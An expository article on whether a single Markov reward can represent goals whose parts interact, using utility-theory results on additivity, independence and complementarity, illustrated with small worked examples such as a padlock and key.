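# Whether a single scalar reward can represent goals with complementarities and exclusions

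## The reward hypothesis and preferences over bundles

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, receiving a number called the reward after each step. The reward is the agent's only specification of its task. One number per step has been enough to train programs that walk, fly and play board games. It is less clear that one number is enough when the things a designer wants interact, so that two of them together are worth far more, or far less, than the sum of their separate values.

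### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent is in a state, which is the information about its situation that it acts on, and it chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. For example, a robot might have to fetch a box from a storeroom. Its state is its location, either the door or the shelf, and its actions are walking, lifting and waiting. The designer might set a reward of −1 for walking, to discourage wandering, and +10 for lifting the box.

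A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "at the door, walk to the shelf; at the shelf, lift". A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one may select an action at random. A run's history is its full sequence of observations and actions.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, the robot that walks and then lifts has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. If the lift fails half the time and the run then ends, the expected return is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5.

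A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. For example, a reward of ten points for lifting a box is Markov if the robot gets it regardless of what it did earlier. If the robot gets the points only when it has not already lifted another box, the reward is not Markov unless the state records the earlier lift. This restriction makes computation easy because the return from now on equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. An algorithm can therefore assign one value to each state and work backwards, without tracking how the robot got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, add a practical reason to use Markov rewards. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so a reward defined over whole histories may be impractical to learn.

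### Sutton's claim

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the field's working assumption that all of "what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Others now call this the reward hypothesis. The signal is the reward, and it is scalar because it is a single number. The usual citations, for instance in *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), are a 2004 page on Sutton's website and a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman, whom Sutton credits with suggesting the hypothesis.

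The reward hypothesis has a good deal of practical support. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and programs to leave mazes by subtracting one point for every step spent inside. In chess, a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else represents the goal completely, even though the pieces interact strongly. This works because the final position shows who won, so a reward computed from the last step alone can score the whole game.

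In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among the field's unexamined assumptions, though they grant that "dogma" is an unfair name for what began as a way of organising thought about goals. They ask researchers to recognise the conditions a goal must meet before a reward can capture it, not to abandon the hypothesis.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines Sutton's sentence phrase by phrase. The paper interprets "goals and purposes" as preferences between outcomes, and it considers two readings of "received", that the agent can compute the reward from what it observes and that an outside observer supplies it. It turns "well thought of" into a testable condition, that some reward and some discount must rank policies exactly as the preferences do. Bowling and colleagues conclude with a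 list of conditions that the preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They also distinguish Sutton's claim from the later and bolder one that reward maximisation can account for intelligence, which *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* disputes.

### Two items, three sets of wishes

Economists have long handled wants that interact by assigning a utility to a whole combination of goods, called a bundle. Utility is a number that is higher the more a person wants something. Two goods are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts, like a left and a right shoe. They are substitutes if the pair is worth less than that sum, as when a second umbrella adds little to the first. Exclusion is a more extreme case, in which each of two things is worth having alone but having both is worse than having one. For example, two medicines may each treat an illness but poison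 the patient when taken together.

A very small environment is enough to study this. An agent passes shelf *a* and then shelf *b*, each holding one item. It takes or leaves each item, and the run ends after the second shelf. The state is only the shelf where the agent stands. The four deterministic policies lead to four bundles: neither item, *a* alone, *b* alone, or both. Three designers might value these bundles as follows.

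| | neither | *a* alone | *b* alone | both | interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild complements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Strict complements | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

Two volumes of a dictionary are mild complements, since each is of some use alone. A padlock and its only key are strict complements, since either one without the other only takes up room. The last column gives the interaction term, *u*(both) − *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) + *u*(neither), where *u* is the utility. It measures how much more item *b* adds when the agent already has *a* than when it has nothing. For the padlock and key, the second item adds 4 if the agent has the first and −1 if it does not, a difference of 5. When the term is zero, the utility is additive, meaning that each item contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other.

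### What a reward stands for

Whether a reward can represent one of these rows depends on what a reward means. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask, "What does a reward of '7' mean?" and approach the question using the distinction in linguistics between an expression's form and its meaning. On their account, the number alone is notation and has no meaning. Rewards combine into a value, by addition across time and by probability weighting across possible outcomes, and the value gets its meaning from the preference over behaviour it corresponds to.

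Abel and Ho point to a classical result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory, that two such utility functions representing the same preferences can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Multiplying every entry in a row of the table by ten and adding three therefore leaves the designer's preferences unchanged. In the interaction term, the constant cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice, while the factor can change the term's size but not its sign. The padlock and key's interaction of exactly 5 therefore depends on the choice of units, but its positive sign reflects the designer's preferences.

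Abel and Ho also give a reason for combining goals before working out behaviour. Suppose a rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one or, in another situation, the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best route for each goal could send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones, whereas the best route for the combined goal collects all three. The goals themselves therefore have to be combined, and standard reinforcement learning combines rewards over time by summing them. This is awkward for a designer who values a combination of outcomes at more or less than the sum of its parts.

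### Three senses of "represent"

At minimum, a designer wants the desired policy to be optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. This is always possible for one fixed deterministic policy. The designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes in the current state, and −1 for any other action. No policy can earn more than +1 per step, and the prescribed policy earns that at every step. This assumes that all runs are equally long. If run length varies, an agent might accept one −1 to prolong the run and collect more +1s, but using rewards of 0 and −1 instead prevents this. The construction doesn't depend on the utilities, so it handles exclusion as easily as any other goal. To get *a* alone, the designer rewards taking at shelf *a* and leaving at shelf *b*.

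The construction makes the policy optimal, but not always uniquely optimal. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states in which the agent never reaches the second state. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same return from the start under every reward.

This achieves rather little, because the designer must already know the right action in every state, which the agent was supposed to find. Bowling and colleagues raise this worry about defining goals through behaviour in general, because the agent then only has to execute a policy that is already part of the goal's definition.

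A more demanding designer wants the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Abel and colleagues motivate this with a grid in which one square is the goal and another is on fire. "Reach the goal quickly" picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that idles harmlessly at the start. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) add in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that training often stops short of the optimum. A reward that ranks all policies correctly is then more likely to give a useful training signal than one that correctly identifies only the best policies.

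Strict complements show the difference. Let *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ be the extra reward for taking each item rather than leaving it, with no discounting because the run is so short. If both equal 1.5, taking both items has a return of 3 and is optimal, as the designer wants. But taking *a* alone has a return of 1.5 and taking nothing has a return of 0, although the designer prefers taking nothing. A half-trained agent that had learned to pick up padlocks but not yet keys would count as making progress. No values of *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ give the correct ranking, which requires *r*ₐ < 0 and *r*ᵦ < 0 because either item alone is worse than nothing, and *r*ₐ + *r*ᵦ > 0 because both together are better than nothing.

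Abel and colleagues also consider a demand between these two, where the designer only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The designer with the exclusion preferences might accept just the two policies that obtain one item alone. No Markov reward makes exactly those two policies optimal, so even this demand cannot be met.

The third demand, which Bowling and colleagues adopt, is that the reward must reproduce the designer's preferences between all lotteries over histories, whether or not a particular environment can produce them. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Goals in this sense are defined independently of the environment, although the environment limits which histories can occur.

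With mild complements, a Markov reward in this environment can rank the bundles correctly but cannot match the designer's preferences over lotteries. A reward of 1 per item gives the four bundles returns of 0, 1, 1 and 2, which puts them in the same order as the designer's utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 5. Suppose one coin flip gives both items or neither, and another gives *a* alone or *b* alone. The designer prefers the first, which has an expected utility of 2.5, to the second, which has an expected utility of 1. Both flips have an expected return of 1, and their expected returns would be equal for any other rewards per item because each flip delivers each item with probability one half. The designer's gap of 1.5 is half the interaction term, and the gap is also half the interaction term in the other two rows. A Markov reward in this environment can therefore match preferences over these lotteries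 only if the interaction is zero.

How much ranking policies differs from ranking lotteries depends on which policies are allowed, and Subramani and colleagues include stochastic ones. An agent that flips a coin at each shelf gets each of the four bundles a quarter of the time. The mild-complements designer values this policy at 7/4, against 1 for taking *a* and leaving *b*, but with equal rewards per item the two policies have equal expected returns. Mild complements therefore pass the ranking test among deterministic policies but fail it once the agent may randomise.

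### Where an interaction can get lost

Maximising an expected sum of Markov rewards involves four separate commitments, and an interaction between items survives some of them without trouble.

One commitment is to assign a single number to each whole outcome. Every row of the table already consists of such numbers, so this commitment does not rule out complements or exclusions. It does require that the designer can compare any two outcomes.

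The utility then has to be written as a sum of rewards over steps. This is harmless too, provided that each reward may depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step brings. For the padlock and key, the agent gets −1 for the first item and +4 for the second, a total of 3. Under exclusion, it gets +1 and then −1.

The representation fails when each reward may depend only on the current step. At shelf *b*, the reward for taking the key would have to be +4 for an agent that carries the padlock and −1 for one that does not, but the state is the same in both cases. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) distinguishes memoryless preferences, under which the past never changes how one compares possible futures, from the stricter kind that yields a plain sum of rewards. Mild complements are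 memoryless, since taking *b* is better whatever the agent did at shelf *a*, but a plain sum of rewards still cannot represent them. Strict complements and exclusion are not memoryless, because the right choice at shelf *b* depends on what the agent did at shelf *a*.

Maximizing expected utility determines how an agent treats risk and places no restriction on how items interact. The agent values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, and gives no extra weight to the worst one. A designer might require that the agent never risk returning with a padlock and no key, however small the probability and however large the gain elsewhere. No finite penalty can express that requirement, because the average will always favor the risk if the probability is small enough or the gain is large enough.

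## When the utility of a bundle splits into a sum

With finitely many bundles, a designer can assign one number to each whole bundle as long as their preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the designer can compare any two bundles, and transitive means that the comparisons never run in a circle. The designer can then list the bundles from worst to best and number them in that order, with equal numbers for ties. For the padlock and key, either item alone gets 1, nothing gets 2 and the pair gets 3. Splitting each number into a sum with one term per item requires much stronger conditions, which economists have worked out.

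### A utility for the whole bundle

Numbering from a list fails when goods come in continuously varying amounts, because no list can hold all the bundles. Preferences then need to be continuous as well as complete and transitive. If the designer strictly prefers one bundle to another, sufficiently small changes to the two bundles must preserve that preference. Debreu, who proved the result in 1954, states the condition in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1984), using the set of all pairs of bundles in which the second is at least as good as the first. Complete and transitive preferences have a continuous utility function exactly when this set is closed, meaning that no sequence of pairs in it converges to a pair outside it. The condition applies only to whole bundles, so it allows complements and exclusions of any strength.

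If more of every good is better, the designer can construct the utility by starting with nothing and adding equal amounts of all the goods until the result is exactly as good as the bundle in question. The amount of each good is then that bundle's utility. Three left shoes and one right shoe are as good as one of each, so their utility is 1. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that if preferences are continuous and strictly increase with every good, a straight line from a smaller bundle that is worse than the given one to a larger bundle that is better contains exactly one bundle that is equally good.

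The standard example of preferences with no utility function is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. Suppose a designer always prefers the safer robot and considers speed only when two robots are equally safe. Safety can be any number between 0 and 1, and a robot is either slow or fast. At each level of safety, a utility function would have to assign different numbers to the slow robot and the fast one, and the gap between any two different real numbers contains a fraction. The gaps at different safety levels could not overlap, because every robot at the higher level is better than every robot at the lower one, so each level would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

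This depends on safety varying continuously, not on any interaction between safety and speed. Fishburn shows that lexicographic preferences over finitely many bundles always have an additive utility. For example, if safety and speed each have whole-number levels from 0 to 9, ten times safety plus speed ranks the bundles correctly. These weights fail when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that maximises the expected score will accept a small enough risk to safety in exchange for extra speed.

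### Preferential independence

An additive utility has the form *u*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ), with one term for each component of the bundle. A component may be a good, an attribute of a product or, as with rewards, what happens at one time step. Additivity makes a utility much easier to specify. In Fishburn's example, ten components with ten levels each combine into ten billion bundles, but an additive utility needs only 100 numbers.

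Writing utility as a sum restricts the preferences it can represent. When two bundles have the same level of a component, its term cancels from the comparison, so the ranking cannot depend on that level. Economists call this property preferential independence. A group of components is preferentially independent of the rest if the designer ranks combinations within the group the same way whatever the levels of the other components.

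Fishburn gives an example with two dinners in which utility doesn't split into a sum. Someone's first choice is steak tonight and chicken tomorrow, followed by chicken tonight and steak tomorrow, then steak both nights, and finally chicken both nights. This person wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's dinner is steak. If each steak counts as an item, this is a case of exclusion, because one steak is better than none but two are worse than one.

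With three or more components, checking preferences about each one separately is not enough to show that utility is additive. The *Separability* chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone choosing a flat by size, location and rent. At £500 a month, this person prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach, and at £400 the preference is reversed. The person may still prefer a larger flat whenever location and rent are equal, and have similarly consistent preferences about location alone and rent alone. But no additive utility fits, because the rent term cancels from both comparisons and leaves two contradictory inequalities about size and location.

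Preferential independence of every group is therefore necessary for additivity. In 1960 Debreu proved that it is also sufficient when at least three components are essential. A component is essential if changing it sometimes affects preferences. The theorem also assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that each component varies over a connected range, such as an interval of real numbers. Wassily Leontief and Paul Samuelson had studied the same problem in 1947 with differential calculus, which requires smooth utilities. Debreu wrote that the newer topological methods, which require only continuity, showed the independence property more clearly.

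Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, extended the theorem to some ranges that Debreu's version had excluded, and cautioned against treating continuity as a harmless technicality. Continuity can add empirical content that is hard to identify, because observed choices may be consistent with each condition of such a theorem alone but not with all of them together.

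Under the theorem's conditions, the terms of an additive utility are nearly unique. One can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each, but any other change either alters the ranking of bundles or leaves a utility that is no longer a sum of separate terms. Preferences over bundles received with certainty are then enough to determine how much one component matters relative to another.

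### Why two components need a further condition

With only two essential components, preferential independence amounts to having a steady order of preference for each. Plenty of utilities meet that requirement without being additive, even after rescaling. Fishburn uses the function *x*·*y* + *x*^*y* (the product of *x* and *y*, plus *x* to the power *y*), which gives these values:

| | *y* = 1 | *y* = 3 | *y* = 5 |
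|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| *x* = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| *x* = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The values rise along every row and down every column, so a higher level of either component is always better. Suppose some additive score *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ranked the nine bundles in the same way. Bundles (2, 1) and (1, 3) both have value 4, so *f*(2) + *g*(1) = *f*(1) + *g*(3). Bundles (1, 5) and (3, 1) both have value 6, so *f*(1) + *g*(5) = *f*(3) + *g*(1). Adding these equations and cancelling common terms gives *f*(2) + *g*(5) = *f*(3) + *g*(3). Bundles (2, 5) and (3, 3) would then have to be equally good, but their values are 42 and 36.

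The Thomsen condition rules out such cases. Gonzales states it in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* for any three levels *x*, *y*, *z* of one component and any three levels *x*′, *y*′, *z*′ of the other. If (*x*, *z*′) is as good as (*z*, *y*′), and (*z*, *x*′) is as good as (*y*, *z*′), then (*x*, *x*′) must be as good as (*y*, *y*′). Wakker shows that for two essential components, a continuous additive utility exists exactly when preferences satisfy this condition, independence and continuity.

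The condition also has a geometric form. On a graph with one component on each axis, the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves, which join bundles that the designer finds equally good, make up three families of curves. If utility is additive, one can stretch the axes until the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983; first published in 1960) relies on a theorem by the geometers Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke about when three families of curves can be straightened in this way. A path around a point P can start at another point on one of the three curves through P and follow curves of the three families, turning each time it meets one of the curves through P. On a grid of parallel lines, the path closes after six steps and forms a hexagon, but on a grid that no stretching can straighten,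 some of these paths fail to close.

A third component removes the need for this extra condition because differences in the first two can be measured against it. Suppose that the third component in Fishburn's example is money and that every group of components is preferentially independent. Let *m* be the amount of money that exactly makes up for having *x* = 1 instead of *x* = 2. By independence, *m* is the same whatever *y* is. The bundles (2, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good, so *m* must also make up for having *y* = 1 instead of *y* = 3, whatever *x* is. Then (2, 5) is as good as (1, 5) plus *m*, which is as good as (3, 1) plus *m* because (1, 5) and (3, 1) are equally good. And (3, 1) plus *m* is as good as (3, 3). Independence alone therefore makes (2, 5) as good as (3, 3), which is not true in the table, so nobody can have the preferences in the table and also treat money as an independent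 third component.

### Components that come in steps

The argument with money needs an amount that compensates exactly, which a third component with only two values may not provide. Gonzales constructs preferences over two continuous components and one two-valued component that satisfy independence throughout but violate the Thomsen condition. The indifference curves for the continuous components have the same shape for both values of the third, as independence requires, but no stretching of the axes makes them straight and parallel. A third component therefore helps only if it can vary finely enough to offset changes in the other two.

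Discrete components can also make the additive utility less unique. Suppose two continuous components contribute between 0 and 1 each, while a third has three levels, worth 0, 4 and 9. The continuous components together contribute at most 2, so they can never make up for a lower level of the third. Values of 0, 3 and 100 for its levels would give the same ranking, so we can infer the order of the three levels from choices between riskless bundles, but not how far apart they are.

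When every component is discrete and there are finitely many bundles, additivity depends on a longer series of tests. Take any list of bundles and make a second list by reshuffling the levels of each component separately. An additive utility gives both lists the same total because they contain the same terms. The bundles in the second list therefore cannot all be at least as good as their counterparts in the first, with at least one strictly better. Fishburn proves that an additive utility exists if and only if preferences pass this test for lists of every length. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes pointed out in 1958 that no fixed length is enough for all finite sets of bundles. For practical use, Fishburn suggests writing each known preference as an inequality between sums and checking whether the inequalities have a common solution.

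### Testing the padlock, the medicines and the dictionary

The longer tests are unnecessary when there are only two items, each of which an agent takes or leaves. If whether the agent prefers to take an item, prefers to leave it or is indifferent never depends on whether it takes the other, some additive score ranks the four bundles correctly. The designer only has to choose the relative sizes of the two terms to put the two middle bundles in the right order.

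Exclusion violates this requirement. Let *f* be the part of an additive score that depends on item *a*:

- The designer prefers *a* alone to neither item, so *f*(take) > *f*(leave).
- The designer prefers *b* alone to both items, so *f*(leave) > *f*(take).

Strict complements lead to the same contradiction in the opposite order. Having nothing is better than having *a* alone, so *f*(leave) > *f*(take). But having both items is better than having *b* alone, so *f*(take) > *f*(leave).

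The term for item *b* cancels in every comparison, so its size doesn't matter. Neither proof involves chance, and both use only the order of the bundles, not the numbers in the designers' tables. Changing the units, rescaling the utilities nonlinearly or making one reward very large therefore cannot make a sum of rewards match that order.

Mild complements pass the test, since one point per volume of the dictionary ranks the four bundles correctly. The designer could also score each volume alone at 1 and the pair at 1.5. This preserves the order, but the interaction term becomes −0.5, so the two volumes look like substitutes. For preferences like these, we can't tell from riskless choices between bundles whether the pair is worth more than the sum of the two volumes' separate values, because any increasing change of scale preserves the ranking and some such changes reverse the sign of the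 interaction.

An additive score that gives each volume the same reward *r* cannot represent the designer's preferences over lotteries. The designer values a fair coin flip between getting both volumes and getting neither at 2.5, and getting *a* for certain at only 1. The score assigns *r* to both options, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer the coin flip.

### The standard forms of complementarity

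Economists use a few formulas for goods that people consume together, and the same distinction between certainty and chance applies to them. For perfect complements the formula is min(*x*, *y*), the smaller of the two amounts. With *x* left shoes and *y* right shoes, it counts the pairs. No rescaling makes this additive. A second left shoe adds nothing if there is one right shoe but completes another pair if there are two, so an additive score would have to give it a value that is both zero and positive. This contradiction arises even though a spare shoe, unlike the padlock without its key, does no harm.

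With the Cobb–Douglas utility *x*^α · *y*^β, where both exponents are positive, each good makes the other more valuable, so the goods look like strong complements. But its logarithm, α log *x* + β log *y*, is additive and ranks all bundles with positive amounts in the same way. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who cares only about wealth and height and whose utility is the product of the two. If each can be 1 or 4, the products are 1, 4, 4 and 16, and the interaction term is 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9. The base-2 logarithms of these products are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and their interaction term is zero.

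The complementarity in a Cobb–Douglas utility is therefore partly an artefact of the utility scale, but taking logarithms to remove it has two limits. First, the logarithm requires positive amounts. If an amount can be zero, extra *x* is worthless when *y* is zero and valuable otherwise, so additivity fails, as it does for shoes. Second, taking logarithms changes attitudes to risk. A coin flip between (1, 1) and (4, 4) has an expected product of 8.5, against 4 for getting (4, 1) for certain, but both options have an expected base-2 logarithm of 2. Someone who maximises the expected product would lose by switching to the additive version.

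The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) utility covers the range between these forms:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where 0 < α < 1, ρ ≤ 1 and ρ ≠ 0.

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily a person replaces one good with the other when their relative price changes. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted sum, and the goods are perfect substitutes. The utility approaches the Cobb–Douglas form as ρ approaches 0, and min(*x*, *y*) as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Raising the utility to the power ρ removes the outer exponent and leaves a sum (for negative ρ, a minus sign restores the preference order). Every CES utility with a finite ρ is thus additive under certainty when amounts are positive, and only the limiting case of perfect complements cannot be written as a sum.

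The dictionary fits this family. With equal weights and amounts of 0 or 1, the pair is worth 2^(1/ρ) times as much as a single volume, which equals 5 when ρ is about 0.43. The elasticity is then about 1.8. Economists commonly classify CES goods with an elasticity above 1 as substitutes, because raising the price of one increases demand for the other. Yet the interaction term is positive. Elasticity and the interaction term measure different things, and the interaction term is the relevant one for an agent that maximises an expected sum.

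### Additive independence when outcomes are uncertain

For lotteries, additivity requires a stronger property, additive independence, which means that preferences depend only on the separate probabilities of each component's levels, not on how the levels occur together. Fishburn shows that, for preferences that follow expected utility, the utility is a sum of one term per component exactly when this property holds. The result covers two or more components, discrete or continuous, provided that all combinations of levels are possible.

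Tests with even chances are enough. In one of Fishburn's exercises, a bridge has an uncertain cost and an uncertain completion time. One gamble gives equal chances of $100 million with four years and of some other cost with some other time. The second gamble pairs the same two costs with the opposite times. Each cost and each time has a probability of one half in both gambles, so someone with an additive utility must be indifferent. Conversely, if a person is indifferent for every choice of the other cost and time, then

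*u*(*x*, *y*) + *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) = *u*(*x*, *y*₀) + *u*(*x*₀, *y*),

where *x*₀ and *y*₀ stand for $100 million and four years. Moving *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) to the right-hand side leaves a term that depends only on *x*, a term that depends only on *y*, and a constant. The utility is therefore additive. The equation is also the requirement that the interaction term be zero. The pair of coin flips over the shelves' bundles is one such test, and all three designers fail it.

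Fishburn also derives the form that reinforcement learning uses. Suppose a plan has an outcome from the same set in each of three or more periods, and the designer's preferences over lotteries on plans depend only on the probabilities of outcomes in each period taken separately. Suppose also that the designer ranks lotteries over a single period's outcomes the same way in every period, and that moving a comparison one period earlier or later does not change the preference. The designer must then maximise the expected value of a weighted sum, in which the same function scores every period's outcome and each period's weight is a constant multiple of the one before. This is an expected discounted return, except that the conditions allow the discount factor to exceed 1. Fishburn doubts that the conditions are reasonable in most situations.

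A weaker assumption allows some interactions. Fishburn shows that if preferences over lotteries depend only on the joint probabilities for each pair of neighbouring periods, then the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring periods. Such a sum can represent the interaction between the padlock and key if the agent passes them in consecutive steps, because one term covers both, but not if a third shelf stands between them.

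### One constant for the interaction

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa popularised a form of utility function that lets components interact but describes the interaction with a single number. It assumes utility independence, which is weaker than additive independence. A component is utility independent if the designer's preferences over lotteries on it do not depend on the levels at which the other components are fixed.

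For two components, set the utility of some baseline bundle to zero, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the utilities of changing one component from that baseline. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, the utility at each level of the second component must equal *u*₂ plus a positive multiple of *u*₁. If the same holds with the components exchanged, the two expressions agree only if *u* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *c*·*u*₁·*u*₂ for some constant *c*. Multiplying by *c* and adding 1 gives

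1 + *c*·*u* = (1 + *c*·*u*₁)(1 + *c*·*u*₂).

With more components, the right-hand side has one factor for each, provided that every group of components is utility independent of the rest. When *c* is zero, the utility is the sum of the component utilities. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are positive, the components are complements when *c* is positive and substitutes when it is negative. For example, if one umbrella is worth 1 and two are worth 1.4, then *c* = −0.6.

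Substituting the values for the three designers, with an empty-handed agent as the baseline, gives the following.

| | *c* | factor for each item, 1 + *c*·*u*ᵢ | product, 1 + *c*·*u*(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild complements | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Strict complements | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Exclusion | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The arithmetic works in every row, but utility independence requires the factors to be positive. A negative factor means that having one item reverses the designer's preferences about the other, as a padlock turns a useless key into a useful one. Only mild complements have positive factors, so the designer can take logarithms, as with Cobb–Douglas, and get an additive score. That score ranks bundles correctly when outcomes are certain, but the agent has to use the product itself to rank lotteries correctly.

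With more than two items, the single constant becomes restrictive. If three items are each worth 1 alone and *c* is 3, every pair must be worth 5 and all three together must be worth (4³ − 1)/3 = 21. When every item is worth having alone, one *c* cannot make some pairs complements and others substitutes, so a designer who wants both has to specify the interactions separately.

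## Complements and exclusions among indivisible items

Two items have only one interaction to specify, but twenty items form more than a million bundles, and how two of them interact may depend on which others the agent already holds. Economists faced this problem when governments began to auction radio frequencies, because a licence for one region is often worth more to a phone company that also holds licences for the neighbouring regions.

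In this literature, a valuation assigns a number to every set of items, with zero for the empty set. Most authors also assume free disposal, meaning an extra item never lowers a bundle's value because the owner can throw it away. This assumption weakens both strict complementarity and exclusion. A padlock without its key is then worth 0 instead of −1, and two medicines that are poisonous together are worth as much as one, because the patient can leave the other in the cupboard. Free disposal suits a buyer better than an agent that acts step by step, because an agent that has already given the patient both medicines cannot take one back.

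### Five kinds of valuation

The following valuations of three items illustrate the main classes.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *c* | *b*, *c* | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Unit-demand | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gross substitutes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Submodular only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supermodular | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

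Under unit demand, a bundle is worth as much as its best item, as for someone who can use only one umbrella. A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In the third row, for example, the first item adds 3, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1. A valuation is supermodular if an item never adds less to the larger set, as in the last row, where the first item adds 1, the second adds 2 and the third adds 3. Additive valuations are both submodular and supermodular. The first four rows are all submodular.

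Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, argue that the absence of complements should be defined as submodularity. The more obvious condition, that no two bundles are worth more together than apart, still allows some complements. In one of their examples, each of three items is worth 2 alone, any pair is worth 3 and all three are worth 5. These values meet that condition, since 2 + 2 is more than 3 and 2 + 3 equals 5. Yet someone who already has one item would gain 1 from either of the others and 3 from both, so those two have become complements. A valuation is submodular exactly when no items become complements in this way, whatever the person already has.

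Suppose a bidder facing a price for each item buys the bundle with the largest surplus, meaning its value minus its total price. The items are gross substitutes if raising some prices never forces the bidder to drop an item whose price has not changed. The fourth row fails this test. At prices of 0, 1 and 2 for *a*, *b* and *c*, the best purchase is *a* and *b*, with a surplus of 3. If the price of *a* rises to 2, the best purchase is *c* alone, with a surplus of 2. The bidder drops *b* although its price did not change, because *b* was useful mainly together with *a*, as a replacement for *c*.

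### Single-item values plus interaction terms

Any valuation can be written as a sum with one term for each set of items, as Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008) show in *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains*. A bundle's value is the total of the terms for all the sets it contains. For three items,

*u*(*abc*) = *w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*) + *w*(*c*) + *w*(*ab*) + *w*(*ac*) + *w*(*bc*) + *w*(*abc*).

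The single-item terms are the values of the items alone. Each pair term is the familiar interaction term, here *w*(*ab*) = *u*(*ab*) − *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*), since the empty set is worth zero. The last term is whatever the others leave unexplained:

*w*(*abc*) = *u*(*abc*) − *u*(*ab*) − *u*(*ac*) − *u*(*bc*) + *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*) + *u*(*c*).

For example, a designer with one door to secure might send an agent past a padlock, its key and a combination lock. The combination lock is worth 2, the padlock with its key is worth 3, and anything the agent carries without a use for it costs 1. (This drops free disposal.)

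| | padlock | key | comb. lock | padlock, key | padlock, comb. lock | key, comb. lock | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| utility *u* | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| term *w* | −1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The combination lock adds 2 if the agent has nothing, only the padlock or only the key, so both of its pair terms are zero. But it adds −1 if the agent has both the padlock and the key. A designer who checked the items two at a time would find that the padlock and key are complements, but would miss that the combination lock excludes having both.

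With 20 items, an additive valuation takes 20 numbers. Adding a term for each of the 190 pairs brings the total to 210, and adding the 1,140 triples brings it to 1,350. A general valuation has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 terms, one for each non-empty bundle, so the expansion is no shorter than a list of every bundle's value unless most of the terms are zero. Chevaleyre and colleagues expect that in many applications only small sets will have non-zero terms, partly because people would find it hard to estimate what a large bundle adds beyond its parts. They suggest that dropping the terms for the largest sets will often give a good approximation.

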